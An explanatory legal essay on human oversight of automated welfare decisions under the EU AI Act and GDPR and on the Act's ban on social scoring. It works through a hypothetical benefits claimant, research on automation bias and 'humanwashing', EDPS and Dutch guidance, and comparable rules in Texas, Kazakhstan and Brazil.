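Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that anyone can enforce it as it stands. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the deployer controls many of the causes, since it sets the workload and decides whether officials answer for their mistakes. The contractor cannot stop the city from giving Eva 200 files. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 26 as requiring deployers to deal with the causes they control. That reading is plausible, though the article doesn't mention automation bias.

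They also fear that providers will think they can meet the duty just by displaying a warning. Eva might see a warning about automation bias every morning, but she would soon dismiss it as fast as she clicks "confirm". They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Awareness is a state of mind and therefore hard to prove, but criminal courts regularly decide what a defendant intended. The greater difficulty is that a single decision rarely reveals a bias. Eva may have refused Nadia's claim because she trusted the score, was in a hurry or honestly misjudged the payslips. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of the review, including the times recorded in the logs. Spending only eight seconds on a file would be strong evidence. But if a claimant sues after a year, the city may have lawfully deleted the logs.

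*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A city could run a small experiment itself by giving two similar groups of officials 50 old claims that the model is now known to have flagged wrongly, and showing the model's score to only one group. If the officials who don't see the score clear 40 claims and those who see it clear only 20, seeing the score has led to 20 more wrong decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this kind of testing could become the "gold standard", but they expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system. They propose that the standards at least refer to current research on the bias, perhaps through a checklist that psychologists have verified.

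Such an experiment can show that the machine led the overseer away from the right decision only if there is a right decision to compare with, and often there isn't one. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example. A provider defines its system as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's and the system fails the provider's test. The employer's overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law, which relies less on fixed statistical thresholds, might support either view.

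This objection is weaker for benefits. Nadia's income is either below the limit or not, and payslips will usually show which. The objection is much stronger where the law requires an official to judge whether a family faces exceptional hardship or an asylum seeker is credible.

Some people make the opposite mistake and trust software less than a person even when the software is more accurate. The Act does not mention this tendency, which is called algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider anxious to comply might encourage overseers to override the software too often. That would do little harm with Nadia's model, but it would matter with the more accurate model imagined earlier, where review already added more errors than it removed.

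Bauer, who runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the question, points out that inspectors can check whether the city appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she could catch an error. He adds that her ability to catch errors fades when the system works well, presumably because she seldom has to use it.

### Taking part and overseeing effectively

Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a person took part in the decision. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read it as requiring someone without whom no decision can emerge, whereas the AI Act requires people who are able to correct the system. An official's meaningful involvement in Nadia's claim therefore probably ends the city's duties under Article 22, but not under the AI Act. The city must still ask whether the official could understand the score and resist it, and the contractor remains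 responsible for the design.

The AI Act's test can therefore protect more people, and it allows remedies that go beyond a single case. Baum and Laux observe that an overseer can correct the software, the reviewer's screen, the reviewer or the organisation around her. A supervisor who noticed that officials were confirming nearly every flag could remove the score from their screens or halve their workload, and the next few hundred claimants would benefit without having to complain.

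But effective oversight does not require anyone to look at Nadia's file. Software could refuse her automatically while a trained official watched the overall results, and that might well satisfy Article 14. Only Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in place, would prevent this. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a city can meet Articles 14 and 26 in full and still break Article 22, because under SCHUFA the score itself may count as an automated decision.

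To satisfy both laws, a city needs someone to decide claims and someone to oversee the system. If it gave Daniel both jobs, he would have to notice his own growing reliance on the score. Baum and Laux treat this double role as a design problem, and the simplest solution is for a colleague who does not decide the claims to oversee the system.

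## The case that human oversight gives false comfort, and what regulators now ask for

A city that appoints one official to decide claims and another to oversee the software may satisfy both European laws on paper. Claimants like Nadia benefit only if those officials notice the software's mistakes and act on them. Critics doubt that officials usually do, and think that a legal requirement for review can make matters worse by leading people to believe that a bad system is safe.

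### What Green found in 41 policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, gathered 41 documents from around the world on how people should take part when governments use algorithms. Of these, 23 were laws and bills, eight were official guidance, and ten covered contested American uses of risk scores in criminal justice and in screening reports of child neglect. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a result, which is narrower than the AI Act's meaning.

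| What the policy calls for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Nominal involvement is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a person makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People often override software for the worse |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | Nobody defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

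Green argued that limits on solely automated decisions have little effect because a person usually makes the final decision already in the most controversial public uses. He was no more hopeful about human discretion, since most of the research he reviewed found that people are bad at judging software's advice, so they accept wrong advice and reject good advice. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were.

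Policies that call for "meaningful" human input usually require a reviewer who can disagree with the software, understands how it works and considers other information. Most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree. Explaining how the software reached a result may make them trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green sees a basic mismatch behind these results. A government buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. This argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the software's information. Daniel could correct Nadia's score because he phoned the warehouse and learned something that was not in the data.

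Weak review wastes money, and Green argues that it also does harm, because the promise of review reassures legislators and courts about software they would otherwise reject. One of his main examples is the Wisconsin ruling on risk scores in sentencing, which Huq also discussed. The court worried about errors and bias in the scores, but it let judges consider them as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is never allowed to change one is useless. He thinks that if the court did not trust the score alone, it had little evidence for trusting the score and a judge together.

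Agencies also cite overrides as proof that their systems are safe. Green replies that if software needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Even perfect human review would not answer every objection to automated decisions. Many opponents of police facial recognition object to the surveillance itself, which would continue even if every match were correct. Green expects good review to make such software harder to oppose, since its defenders could point to the review as quality control.

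### Blame for the nearest person

A reviewer also gives the agency someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to use software with low accuracy on Black faces in a city where most residents are Black, Green holds them more responsible than the detectives.

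In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but traces their mistake to the control room's design and adds that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

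The idea applies less neatly when the operator was plainly careless. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still classes her as a moral crumple zone, because the car's system had also failed to recognise the victim. According to the EDPS, American accident investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's weak arrangements for keeping her attentive.

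Eva's name is at the bottom of Nadia's refusal letter. If Nadia lost her flat and a newspaper took up the case, the city could discipline Eva for confirming the refusal in eight seconds, but not whoever gave her 200 files. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) proposes that the law assign responsibility according to how each review arrangement works, because failures are often outside the reviewer's control.

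### Quasi-automation and "humanwashing"

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term quasi-automation for reviews like Eva's, in which a person rubber-stamps the results of an otherwise automated process. He discusses EU border guards, who have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Human reviewers may have too little time, weak qualifications, poor support or incomplete information. They may have to adapt to the system when it should serve them, and they may rarely disagree with it. The seventh sign is heavy personal liability, which suggests to Wagner that the organisation employs the person partly to take the blame. He would extend the rules on automated decisions to quasi-automated ones, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber's risk team.

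Wagner's test of regular disagreement is hard to reconcile with Green's advice. If officials rejected 75% of the flags, Wagner could take this as evidence of independent judgment, while Green would say that the software is too poor to use. Both could be right about Nadia's agency, but we can't tell from the rate alone whether the officials rejected the right flags.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) also criticises the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to show a system in the best light without disclosing its drawbacks. It calls this practice humanwashing and compares it to greenwashing. In remote-controlled machinery, a human controller is part of a loop because they receive information from sensors and send instructions back to the machine. In Nadia's case, data go in and a decision comes out, with no such return path. Everyday usage adds to the confusion, because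 keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information without normally expecting them to act on it.

Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who sees the phrase to ask how the person affects the decisions and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. A city could ask a contractor these questions before signing a contract. The test may be a little too strict, though, because a person can make a difference that error rates do not measure.

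### What the person is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine roles that a person might have and want policymakers to choose among them deliberately. One is correction, which covers fixing errors, countering bias, and fitting a general result to a particular situation, as Daniel did when he took account of Nadia's shifts. Other roles include taking over when the system breaks down (resilience), giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects, and answering for the result.

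An official can do one of these jobs well and another badly. Someone who phones Nadia, listens politely and explains the refusal may protect her dignity and make the decision easier to accept, yet leave a wrong decision in place. If the law requires only human involvement, the city can cite that call as evidence that it complied.

Crootof and colleagues would therefore regulate the whole arrangement of people and software, "rather than carelessly placing a human in the loop". The requirements would depend on the official's role. An official who has to take over when the software breaks down needs practice at deciding claims without it, and one who corrects individual results needs the payslips and enough time to read them.

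### Green's alternative

Green would require an agency to show that it should use an algorithm at all before using one for important decisions. This approach, which he calls institutional oversight, shifts the main responsibility from the official who reviews the software's output to the agency's leaders and the elected body that supervises them. He does not want governments to ban all algorithms or to let them run without human reviewers.

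The agency starts by writing a report. It must rule out uses that are wrong no matter how accurate the software is, and Green includes police facial recognition among these. It then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how far anyone can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide; software helps only where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
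| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Software makes most or all decisions | People decide; software helps only where research shows a benefit |

Checking whether Nadia's income is under the limit takes little discretion, but her agency's fraud score is untrustworthy. People should therefore make the decision, and they should see the score only if tests show that it helps them. If the law also required a judgment about whether she faced exceptional hardship, Green would remove the score altogether.

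Where people and software will work together, the agency must test them together, since people can use an accurate algorithm badly. Green suggests quick online experiments with members of the public to find out what goes wrong, followed by laboratory trials with the officials who would use the software. The agency should presume that review does not work until the trials show that it does. It also needs a plan for monitoring the system after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

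The agency then publishes its report, and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green offers a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for cities. A department there that wants surveillance technology must describe the technology's uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting the plan. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do with new regulations.

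Such a process might have stopped Robodebt if the report had included the legal advice that the proposal to Cabinet left out. It is less certain to protect people whom voters distrust, because a council under pressure to cut benefit fraud might readily approve a score that wrongly flags 490 claimants. Small councils may also struggle to pay for trials, though several could share the cost if they used the same software in the same way.

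### Four conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers accept much of this evidence but think better design can make review work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

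A human overseer has causal power if she can change the outcome. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

An overseer has epistemic access when they know enough to recognise a problem and choose a remedy. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked it because their instruments gave misleading readings, and Eva lacked it because she had no payslips.

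Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Severe lack of sleep can have the same effect.

An overseer must also want to reduce the risk, which Sterz and colleagues call having fitting intentions. A racist who oversees university admissions could override high rankings for people of colour. Workplace pressure can also distort an official's intentions. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt staff who were formally responsible for checking debt notices processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

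On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for what happens. This supports Elish's complaint about blame. If Eva lacked the time and information to judge Nadia's claim, she was not an effective reviewer, and it would be unfair to hold her fully responsible for the refusal.

The four conditions are more useful for finding faults in a review process than for proving that it works. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge but leave open how much is enough. If Eva had every document and still missed an error, someone could always say her knowledge had been insufficient. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is easier to measure. It also proposes dividing the work, so that one person corrects individual results,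 others look for patterns over days or weeks, and a compliance officer enforces the rules.

The reviewer's workload affects both accuracy and motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with expertise in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline marks or the AI's known weaknesses. That approach might be reasonable for an examiner, but a benefits office that used it would send out some refusals that no one had reviewed.

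### What the regulators ask for

The EDPS adopted the four conditions in its 2025 briefing, but it shares many of Green's doubts. It warned that organisations may neglect testing because they assume a reviewer will catch any faults.

In May 2026 the EDPS followed this with a practical list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they review. They should be able to stop the whole system if they suspect a general fault, without fear of reprisal. The institution should regularly plant errors to see whether reviewers notice them, much as airports add fake weapons to the X-ray images that security staff examine.

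The institution should also record and analyse every override, and audit a fixed share of all decisions, such as 10%, including favourable ones. If a decision has legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, more than one person should review the case independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements. After a failure, the institution should look for the underlying cause rather than someone to blame.

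Institutions use the checklist to assess themselves, and the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance. It has no pass mark and does not specify how long a case needs.

The Dutch AP published guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance, so an organisation has to consider the reviewer's screen and timetable as well as their training and authority. The AP warns that intervention must be more than symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear screen can affect the decision.

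### A review process for Nadia's benefits office

Nadia's agency could apply this advice as follows (the times and workloads are invented). Its software flags 640 claims a year. The agency allows 45 minutes for each flagged file and gives no reviewer more than eight a day, which fills six hours. If more flags arrive, they wait. After ten days the agency pays the claimant provisionally, where the law allows it, so that an honest person doesn't lose her home because of a backlog.

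Eva spends the first 20 minutes on Nadia's form and payslips with the score hidden, and records a provisional view. The screen then shows the score of 65, the points that produced it, and a reminder that about three in four flagged claimants are honest. She has 15 minutes to telephone Nadia or the warehouse and 10 to write her reasons. She must write as much to accept a flag as to reject it, because officials who have to file a report after every override may avoid overriding the system, as Sterz and colleagues warn.

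If Eva proposes a refusal, Daniel spends 30 minutes on the file without seeing the score or her decision. If they disagree, a supervisor decides and records the reason. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 40% of the flags on honest people. Eva alone would refuse 196 of the 490 honest people flagged. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 16% of those flags, or 78 people. The gain would be smaller if they made some of the same mistakes, for example because both found irregular wages suspicious. If each also confirms 70% of the flags on cheats, Eva proposes about 300 refusals a year and Daniel reaches the opposite decision on half of them.

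The log records each decision, the time it took and what was on the screen. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for emergencies, also suggests recording what an operator could see. If Nadia challenged a refusal, her lawyer could use the log to find out whether Eva had the payslips on her screen.

Each year the agency mixes 40 invented files with the real ones. Half describe honest claimants whom the software has wrongly flagged, and half describe cheats. The agency sends no letters or payments for these files. The override rate alone can't show whether an official who rejects 75% of all flags is choosing carefully or at random, but an official who clears 18 of the 20 honest claimants and only four of the 20 cheats can clearly tell them apart.

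Any reviewer can stop the software. If Eva sees that it has flagged six warehouse workers in one morning because their employer changed its payroll dates, she can stop the flagging while her colleagues keep processing claims. An auditor from outside the team rereads one in ten reviewed files, including both approvals and refusals.

| Task | Files a year | Minutes each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
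| First review of every flag | 640 | 45 | 480 |
| Second review of proposed refusals | 300 | 30 | 150 |
| Supervisor's decision on disagreements | 150 | 20 | 50 |
| Invented files | 40 | 45 | 30 |
| Audit | 64 | 30 | 32 |
| **Total** | | | **742** |

This is less than half of one full-time job, so a city that handles 10,000 claims a year could probably afford it. The cost depends mainly on the number of flags. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 notices a week, reviewing each for 45 minutes would have occupied more than 400 officials. The Australian government would have had to hire them or send far fewer notices.

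### When a system fails the test

Suppose the reviewers clear only ten of the 20 honest claimants in the invented files. The agency could follow the EDPS's advice by looking for the cause, retraining the reviewers and changing the screen. The checklist does not require it to stop using the score in the meantime. Green would not let the agency use the score to assist its officials without evidence that they can oversee it and that it improves their decisions.

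The EDPS broadly agrees with Green in principle. It says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until someone has dealt with the risks. Under that advice, Nadia's agency should never have launched its model. The 2025 briefing also supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. But the briefing and the checklist are only advice, and the assessment the AI Act requires does not depend on anyone's approval.

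A city might object that its officials would do worse without the score. If they checked 640 claims at random, they could expect to find only about 13 cheats, compared with 150 among the flagged claims. Green's test allows for this because it depends on whether the software improves decisions. But he says the meaning of "improves" depends on the context, so a council could decide that finding 137 more cheats is worth troubling hundreds of honest people.

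When a decision requires little discretion and the software is trustworthy, Green would let the software decide mainly or entirely alone, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Article 22 of the GDPR is stricter, since it would still require one of its exceptions to apply.

A pass mark would be hard to set with so few invented files. Suppose the agency requires its reviewers to clear at least 16 of the 20 honest claimants. Reviewers who clear 85% of honest claimants in the long run would fail about one year in six, and reviewers who clear only 60% would pass about one year in twenty. More invented files would make the test more reliable, but reviewing them would take time that real claimants need.

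Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies, a poor result on the invented files could also oblige the city to suspend the system. This gives the city an incentive not to test, since it will have less evidence against its own software if it never plants such files. Green's proposal removes that incentive, because an agency could not start using the software without test results.

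## The case for banning social scoring outright

Green's proposal would let an agency use a fraud score once tests showed that it improved decisions. People who want to ban social scoring think it is wrong for a government to combine what it knows about someone's family, bills and spare time into a verdict on the whole person, and then apply that verdict whenever the person needs something from the government. They would still object if tests showed that the score was accurate and a careful person reviewed each decision.

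The objection is partly about freedom. If Nadia knew that an overdue library book could count against her rent support, she would have reason to watch her conduct everywhere, including in parts of life that the law leaves to her. The objection is also about fairness. A library fine is a few euros, and the matter ends when she pays. Once the city includes the fine in a score, she could lose a flat or a nursery place because of the same lateness, and she might never learn why.

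The main objection to a ban is that a score doesn't punish anyone. Nathan Genicot, in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, expects AI developers to argue that they are only looking for facts that predict something else. Suppose 4% of claimants with overdue library books cheat, compared with 2% of the rest. An agency would catch more fraud by checking the people with overdue books first. Supporters of a ban can answer that 96% of those people are honest, and that the agency would be troubling them over something unrelated to their claims.

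But few people think that behaviour in one part of life should never count in another. A school may refuse to hire someone with a conviction for assault, because the conviction is relevant to the job. Much of the dispute is therefore about how closely the behaviour must relate to the decision, and the EU has tried to define this in law.

### Three conditions that must all be met

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act bans social scoring only if three conditions are all met. The second and third conditions each contain alternatives, and meeting any one of them satisfies that condition.

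| Condition | Alternatives within it |
|---|---|
| Someone markets an AI system, puts it into service or uses it | Any of these acts |
| The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time | By their social behaviour, or by their personal or personality characteristics |
| The score leads to worse treatment | In an unrelated setting, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour |

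Because the first condition covers selling as well as using, an authority could act against Nadia's contractor before any city had started using the model. The lawyers Evans and Nance note that the article does not use the Act's defined terms "provider" and "deployer". They think it also applies to a firm that supplies a banned system under someone else's brand.

The ban covers only AI, so it would probably not have applied to Robodebt's averaging. However, the exemption for minor tasks can take a system out of the high-risk class but not out of the Article 5 ban, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

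A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. It must concern people, so the ban usually does not cover a rating of a company, although it could cover a school's overall score if that score combined assessments of the pupils and directly affected them. The Commission takes "over a certain period of time" to mean that the data must span a period, which excludes a single rating based on one narrow setting. It gives the example of a network of cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp that assesses whether particular migrants are likely to abscond. Nadia's score would also meet this condition, because it uses a year of addresses and several months of pay.

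The terms for what the score measures are very broad. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car. Genicot finds it hard to imagine an AI score of an individual that would not fit. Even an ordinary credit score fits, so only the third condition, on how someone uses the score, can separate lawful scoring from banned scoring.

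The Act covers both "detrimental" treatment, which harms the person, and "unfavourable" treatment, which leaves them worse off than others but need not cause any particular damage. The European Commission counts singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection as unfavourable. A reward can have the same effect when it moves some families up a housing queue and others down. The Act also covers treatment that has not yet happened if the system is intended to produce it or capable of doing so.

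### Unrelated settings and excessive penalties

The first kind of banned treatment depends on where the data came from. A tax authority would break the rule if it used taxpayers' social habits or internet connections to help choose which returns to inspect. A labour office would also break it by scoring unemployed people on their marital status, chronic illnesses or addictions as well as their age and education. The European Commission compares this second example to the Polish system that sorted jobseekers into three groups.

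The other kind depends on whether the consequences are justified and fit what the person did. In one of the Commission's examples, an agency removes children from their families after lapses as small as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine. In another, a municipality withdraws benefits from residents it considers untrustworthy, partly because they returned library books late, put rubbish out on the wrong day or did too little volunteering.

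Genicot notes that a score may rest on characteristics such as age, but the proportionality test mentions only social behaviour, which he takes to mean things a person does and could answer for. Age is not conduct that can be more or less serious, so it makes little sense to ask whether a refusal is proportionate to it. The word "unjustified" may cover such cases, since the Commission applies it to treatment that lacks a legitimate aim.

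### Two fraud scores for one welfare office

Suppose Nadia's city is considering two new AI models, both trained on past investigations. Under either model, an investigator visits any claimant who reaches 60 points, and payments continue in the meantime.

The first model adds 35 points if the claimant's spouse has a certain nationality, 20 for frequent posting on social media late at night, and 10 for having no internet connection at home. A claimant with all three scores 65. The second compares the claimant's declared earnings for each of the past 12 months with the employer's payroll reports. It adds more points for larger and more frequent mismatches, and a claimant with six substantial mismatches scores 60.

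| | Spouse and social media | Declared income |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluates people over time | Yes, by family and online behaviour | Yes, by earnings and what they declared |
| Worse treatment | Yes, an extra inspection | Yes, an extra inspection |
| Unrelated setting | Yes | No, because income decides the claim |
| Unjustified or disproportionate | Probably | Probably not |
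| **Result** | **Banned** | **Allowed** |

The first model closely resembles a European Commission example in which a welfare agency estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality, an internet connection and behaviour on social platforms. The city could not justify the model by proving that late-night posting correlated with fraud in its old files. The model would probably also break discrimination law.

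The second model fully meets two of the three conditions, and it also leads to worse treatment. It is lawful because the treatment takes place in the setting the data belong to. The Commission accepts that an agency may estimate fraud risk from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit. The city would still have to show that it was entitled to the payroll reports.

The second model could become illegal if the city sent a different letter, even if the software stayed the same. If the city responded to a €40 mismatch by stopping all payments and demanding back a year's rent support, the penalty would be out of proportion to the behaviour. Passing the scores to private landlords, who might use them to turn tenants away, would raise the problem of using them in an unrelated setting. Genicot's central point is that no score is inherently "social", so the same score can be lawful in one office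 and banned in another.

### Why a reviewer does not lift the ban

When Eva had twenty minutes and the payslips, her review probably took Nadia's refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The ban on social scoring can still apply after such a review, because the score need not be the only cause of the treatment. The European Commission considers the ban to apply even when officials add their own assessment of further facts, as long as the score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the final decision.

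So if the city used the model based on spouses and social media, it could not defend a refusal just by showing that Eva had read the file. It would have to show that the score made little difference to her decision. To test this, two similar groups of officials could decide the same 100 flagged claims, with only one group seeing the scores. If that group refuses 50 claims and the other refuses 20, the score accounts for 30 of the 50 refusals. If the figures are 22 and 20, the score hardly matters, but the city may then have had little reason to buy the software.

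The Commission gives no figure for how much influence is enough. Genicot expects that a score would have to play a decisive role, and that the ban is less likely to apply when the score is one element among many. That could be a stricter test, because a score that decides one refusal in five might be important without being decisive in most cases. He expects the reasoning in SCHUFA to apply here too, so that a score bought from another organisation can count, and the Commission agrees.

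Human review comes too late when authorities use a score to choose whom to investigate. The inspection is itself unfavourable treatment, and a reviewer who later approves the claim cannot undo it.

The next ban in the Act, Article 5(1)(d), treats human involvement differently. It forbids AI predictions that a person will commit a crime if the predictions rest "solely" on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The rule on social scoring does not include the word "solely".

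### What stays lawful, and why companies are covered

Recital 31 of the Act protects lawful evaluations that have a specific purpose. Fraud detection, credit scoring and staff appraisals can continue if the data are relevant and the consequences are fair. The European Commission gives examples from lending and insurance to show which evaluations it would allow and which it would treat as banned.

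| Field | Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Scoring customers by their income, expenses and debts, in line with consumer law | Deciding on a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics |
| Insurance | Raising a car premium in proportion to the risky driving that a device has recorded | Refusing life cover or raising its price because of unrelated spending data from a bank |

More specific laws can clarify which scoring is lawful. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess people on their financial circumstances and forbids them from taking information from social networks. A lender that follows such a rule has a good argument that its score is lawful. The Commission also allows an online shop to offer faster refunds to regular customers who return few items, because everyone else can still use the normal process. It does not treat passengers' star ratings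 of a driver as social scoring unless an AI system combines them with other data to evaluate the driver in a way that meets all three conditions.

The police have more freedom than most to combine data about people's social behaviour from several settings. They may do so if the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the treatment is proportionate under criminal and police law, but the separate ban on crime prediction still limits them.

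When an authority investigates, the provider and the deployer have to show that their practice is legitimate. They must explain how the system works, which data it uses and where the data came from. This matters to someone like Nadia, who could hardly prove from the outside what a model had inferred about her.

The Commission's original proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities. According to Genicot, European data protection authorities suggested extending the ban to companies, and the Council and Parliament agreed. He points to American, Canadian and British credit scores, which agencies first produced for lenders but which landlords, employers and car insurers later began to use. A person who missed a few payments could lose a loan, then a tenancy and a job offer. Genicot thinks the ban could apply to a landlord in the EU who used a credit score this way, even though nobody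 had designed the score for that purpose.

Public scoring differs from private scoring because a customer can try another insurer, while Nadia has only one welfare office. That difference shrinks if every insurer buys the same score.

### Fines, and whether anyone has paid one

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for an EU institution is €1.5 million. A city might pay nothing, depending on national law, as with the high-risk duties. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority.

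The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but sources differ on when enforcement began. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* dates the enforcement provisions to 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. Both dates have some basis, because the Act's chapter on penalties began to apply in 2025 and its chapter on market surveillance, which gives authorities their powers to investigate, began to apply a year later. When the Commission published its report in May 2026, member states were still designating the authorities that would enforce the ban.

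There was little enforcement in the first year. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) recorded no formal action against any prohibited practice up to April 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum knew of none on social scoring. According to a law firm's bulletin, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office has also been able to enforce the rules on prohibited practices since August. The office has said it prefers to start assessing compliance through technical discussions with companies.

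Denmark has moved faster. Its digital agency announced in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices in September, with telemarketing among the industries it visited. A call centre seems more likely to use software that reads employees' emotions, which the Act also bans at work, than a social score. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the Act's first enforcement test. As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have fined anyone or stopped a system for social scoring.

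### Bans outside the EU

The closest American counterpart is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. It borrows much of the EU's wording, but its ban on social scoring binds only government bodies. A private insurer in Texas may therefore do things that Article 5 forbids in the EU, subject to other laws.

The Texan rule is broader than the EU's in two ways. It does not require the evaluation to extend over a period of time, and it adds a third kind of banned result to the EU's two, the infringement of a right under the federal or state constitution or other law. But it applies only if the agency uses the system with the intent to assign a social score or similar rating. An agency might say it only meant to estimate fraud, and a court would then have to decide whether "65, high risk" is a similar rating. In the EU, by contrast, a score can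 become social through its use, whatever its makers intended.

The Texas attorney general enforces the act and must give an offender 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Individuals cannot sue under the act. If Nadia lived in Houston, she could report her agency but would depend on the attorney general to pursue it.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. It looks stricter than the EU's rule because it doesn't limit the ban to scores that lead to disproportionate treatment or treatment in unrelated settings. But it isn't legally binding, and because it doesn't define social scoring, a government can endorse it and keep its existing scores under another name.

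Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Brazil's Senate approved a narrower bill in December 2024. It covers only public authorities, and only a "universal" score that controls access to goods, services and public policies in an illegitimate or disproportionate way. That wording fits a government that gives every citizen a single number, but it would be harder to apply to a fraud score that one welfare office uses for one benefit.

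### Is the European ban too narrow or too vague?

One criticism of Article 5(1)(c) is that it bans very little. Genicot describes the view that it is only a vague safeguard against a future authoritarian government, drafted with China in mind, and that scoring in Europe will continue as before. The Act partly supports this view by listing credit scoring and benefit decisions as high-risk uses, which are legal if the provider and deployer follow the rules. The European Commission also says authorities should interpret all the Act's bans narrowly, because breaches interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines.

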